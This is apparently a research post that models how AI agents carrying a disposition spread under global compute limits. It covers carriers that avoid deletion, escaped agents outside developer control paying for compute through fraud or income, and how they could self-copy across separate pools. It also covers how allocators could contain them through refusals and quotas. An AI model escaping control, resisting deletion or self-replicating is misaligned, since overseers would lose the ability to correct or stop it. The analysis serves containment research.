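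The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million "AI workers" for early 2026, each working 40 hours a week, which is equivalent to 1.6 million agents running nonstop. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, those 1.6 million would become about 25 million by the end of 2027, not far below the bottom of Li and Bye's range. The agreement is partly luck, since growth may slow and the two methods differ.

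The choice of definition can affect the estimate far more than the number of chips. In an earlier estimate for OpenAI alone, Epoch AI noted that dividing the company's computing power by that of a human brain gives around 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than its own method gives. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis may narrow such gaps. It replays recorded tasks of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Multiplying that number by the available megawatts would give K directly.

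Even large errors in K are tolerable when estimating how a disposition spreads. K affects the calculation mainly through the starting share, because a single carrier is a smaller fraction of a larger population. Ignoring chance, the descendants of one carrier with a 5 percent advantage need 355 periods to make up half of a population of 33 million agents, 389 periods for 171 million, and 438 for 1.9 billion.

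#### Share of agents and share of computing power

By these estimates, a frontier agent uses as much computing power as 11 to 58 agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Carriers on a model that needs little computing power could therefore outnumber all other agents while using a small share of the hardware. If a tenth of the hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rest ran frontier models, there would be about 190 million DeepSeek agents and 30 to 154 million frontier agents. The DeepSeek agents would be dominant by the definition used here, with 10 percent of the computing power. Share of computing power is the better measure of how much work carriers can do, and share of agents is the better measure of how often a person will meet one.

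K also limits only agents that are running. An OpenClaw agent that wakes for one minute in every 30 uses a thirtieth of a place, so the hardware for 33 million nonstop agents could serve about a billion of these. An agent that isn't running needs only storage, and a million sets of 50 KB files fit in 50 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Running out of computing power therefore removes carriers from the count without necessarily ending their lineages, because somebody can restart them from stored files years later.

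### Separate pools

The calculation for a shared limit assumes that a carrier can take any place a non-carrier vacates. If carriers can run on only 1 percent of the computing power, they can never have more than that 1 percent, however fast they copy themselves.

Suppose an escaped agent has access to 100,000 of 10 million places. Its copies fill them in about 17 weeks if they double weekly, or about 17 hours if they double hourly, but either way its share stops at 1 percent. The carriers' overall share is the average of their shares in each pool, weighted by the pool's portion of the population. If carriers make up all of a 1 percent pool and 0.1 percent of the remaining 99 percent, their overall share is about 1.1 percent.

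Pools can grow at different rates. If the main pool grows 4.6-fold in a year and the escaped agents' pool doesn't grow, the number of escaped agents stays at 100,000 but their share falls from 1 percent to about 0.22 percent. If both pools grow 4.6-fold, the escaped agents' share stays at 1 percent and their number rises to 460,000.

The barrier between pools has to keep out copies as well as running agents. People might download instruction files that escaped agents have posted, or train a model on text that those agents wrote. Whether a small leak matters depends on the sign of s in the main pool. Suppose that in each period carriers from outside take 0.1 percent of the main pool's places. If carriers there have a 5 percent disadvantage, their share settles at about 2 percent, where new arrivals offset the decline, as they do when training keeps producing carriers. If carriers have a 5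 percent advantage, they make up half of the main pool after about 80 periods.

### What escaped agents could pay for

Agents outside their developers' control have to steal computing power, find someone to donate it, or pay for it. If they pay, their pool is as large as their income allows:

capacity of the pool = total income / cost of running one agent.

Li and Bye estimate that a fifth of the computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. At that rate, one percent of all the computing power would cost roughly $130 to $265 billion a year. A fifth of the hardware can run 6.6 to 34 million frontier agents, so running one nonstop costs about $76,000 to $800,000 a year, or $9 to $92 an hour.

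Nobody knows how much escaped agents could earn. If they took in $1 billion a year, from fraud or honest work, they could pay for 1,200 to 13,000 frontier agents, or 0.004 to 0.008 percent of the computing power. At the same price per unit of computing power, they could pay for roughly 70,000 to 150,000 agents on a model as economical as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would be a lot of agents for the police to find, but a tiny share of the population.

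Money also limits the speed of copying. An agent's files are quick to copy, but each copy needs a server that somebody has to pay for every month. If an agent earns 20 percent more than it costs to run and spends the whole surplus on copies, the population grows by 20 percent a month, and one agent takes more than three years to become 1,200. Growth stops when competition for the same victims or customers reduces income per agent to the cost of running one.

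The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A fixed income therefore pays for more and more agents of a given ability, but not necessarily for a larger share, because everyone else's agents become cheaper too. The share depends on the escaped agents' income relative to what everyone else pays.

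A glut would change that comparison. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, well below what the hardware could bring in at today's prices. If $1 trillion paid for the same fifth of the computing power, prices would be 2.6 to 5.3 times lower, and $1 billion would pay for 0.02 percent of the total. Some chips would also sit idle, so the population would behave more like one with free places, where fast copying matters more than persistence.

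### Who allocates the capacity

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The companies that develop the best-known models own or rent much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI had about 1.7 million of a total of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

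These companies affect different terms of the equations. Data-centre owners set K by buying chips, and divide it into pools by deciding who may rent the chips. Developers influence the deletion rates by retiring models on their own schedules, and the copying rates by setting prices and usage limits. Customers decide which of their own agents to copy and which to delete.

Changing K alone doesn't change which kind of agent gains share. If governments halved the number of chips, there would be half as many carriers, but their share of the population would grow at the same rate as before. During the cut itself, carriers that are hard to delete would do particularly well, for the same reason that persistence is worth 10 percent when operators delete half the agents and make no copies.

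To stop carriers from spreading, an allocator has to copy them less often than non-carriers. In a full population, carriers that avoid one deletion in ten stop spreading if their copying rate is below 90 percent of the non-carriers' rate. The allocator therefore has to refuse more than one in ten of the copies that carriers request, beyond any it refuses to everyone. If it recognises and refuses one in five, carriers decline at a tenth of the deletion rate. Their number relative to non-carriers then halves every 14 days if operators delete half of the agents daily, but only every 693 days if operators delete 1 percent daily.

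An allocator that can't recognise carriers can still limit them with fixed quotas. If a hundred customers each have 1 percent of the places and none can use another's, a disposition that takes over one customer's agents stops at 1 percent of the places, as long as customers don't exchange files. Quotas waste computing power when one customer's places sit idle while another's agents wait. That gives data centre owners a reason to let customers use each other's idle places, which turns the separate pools back into one.
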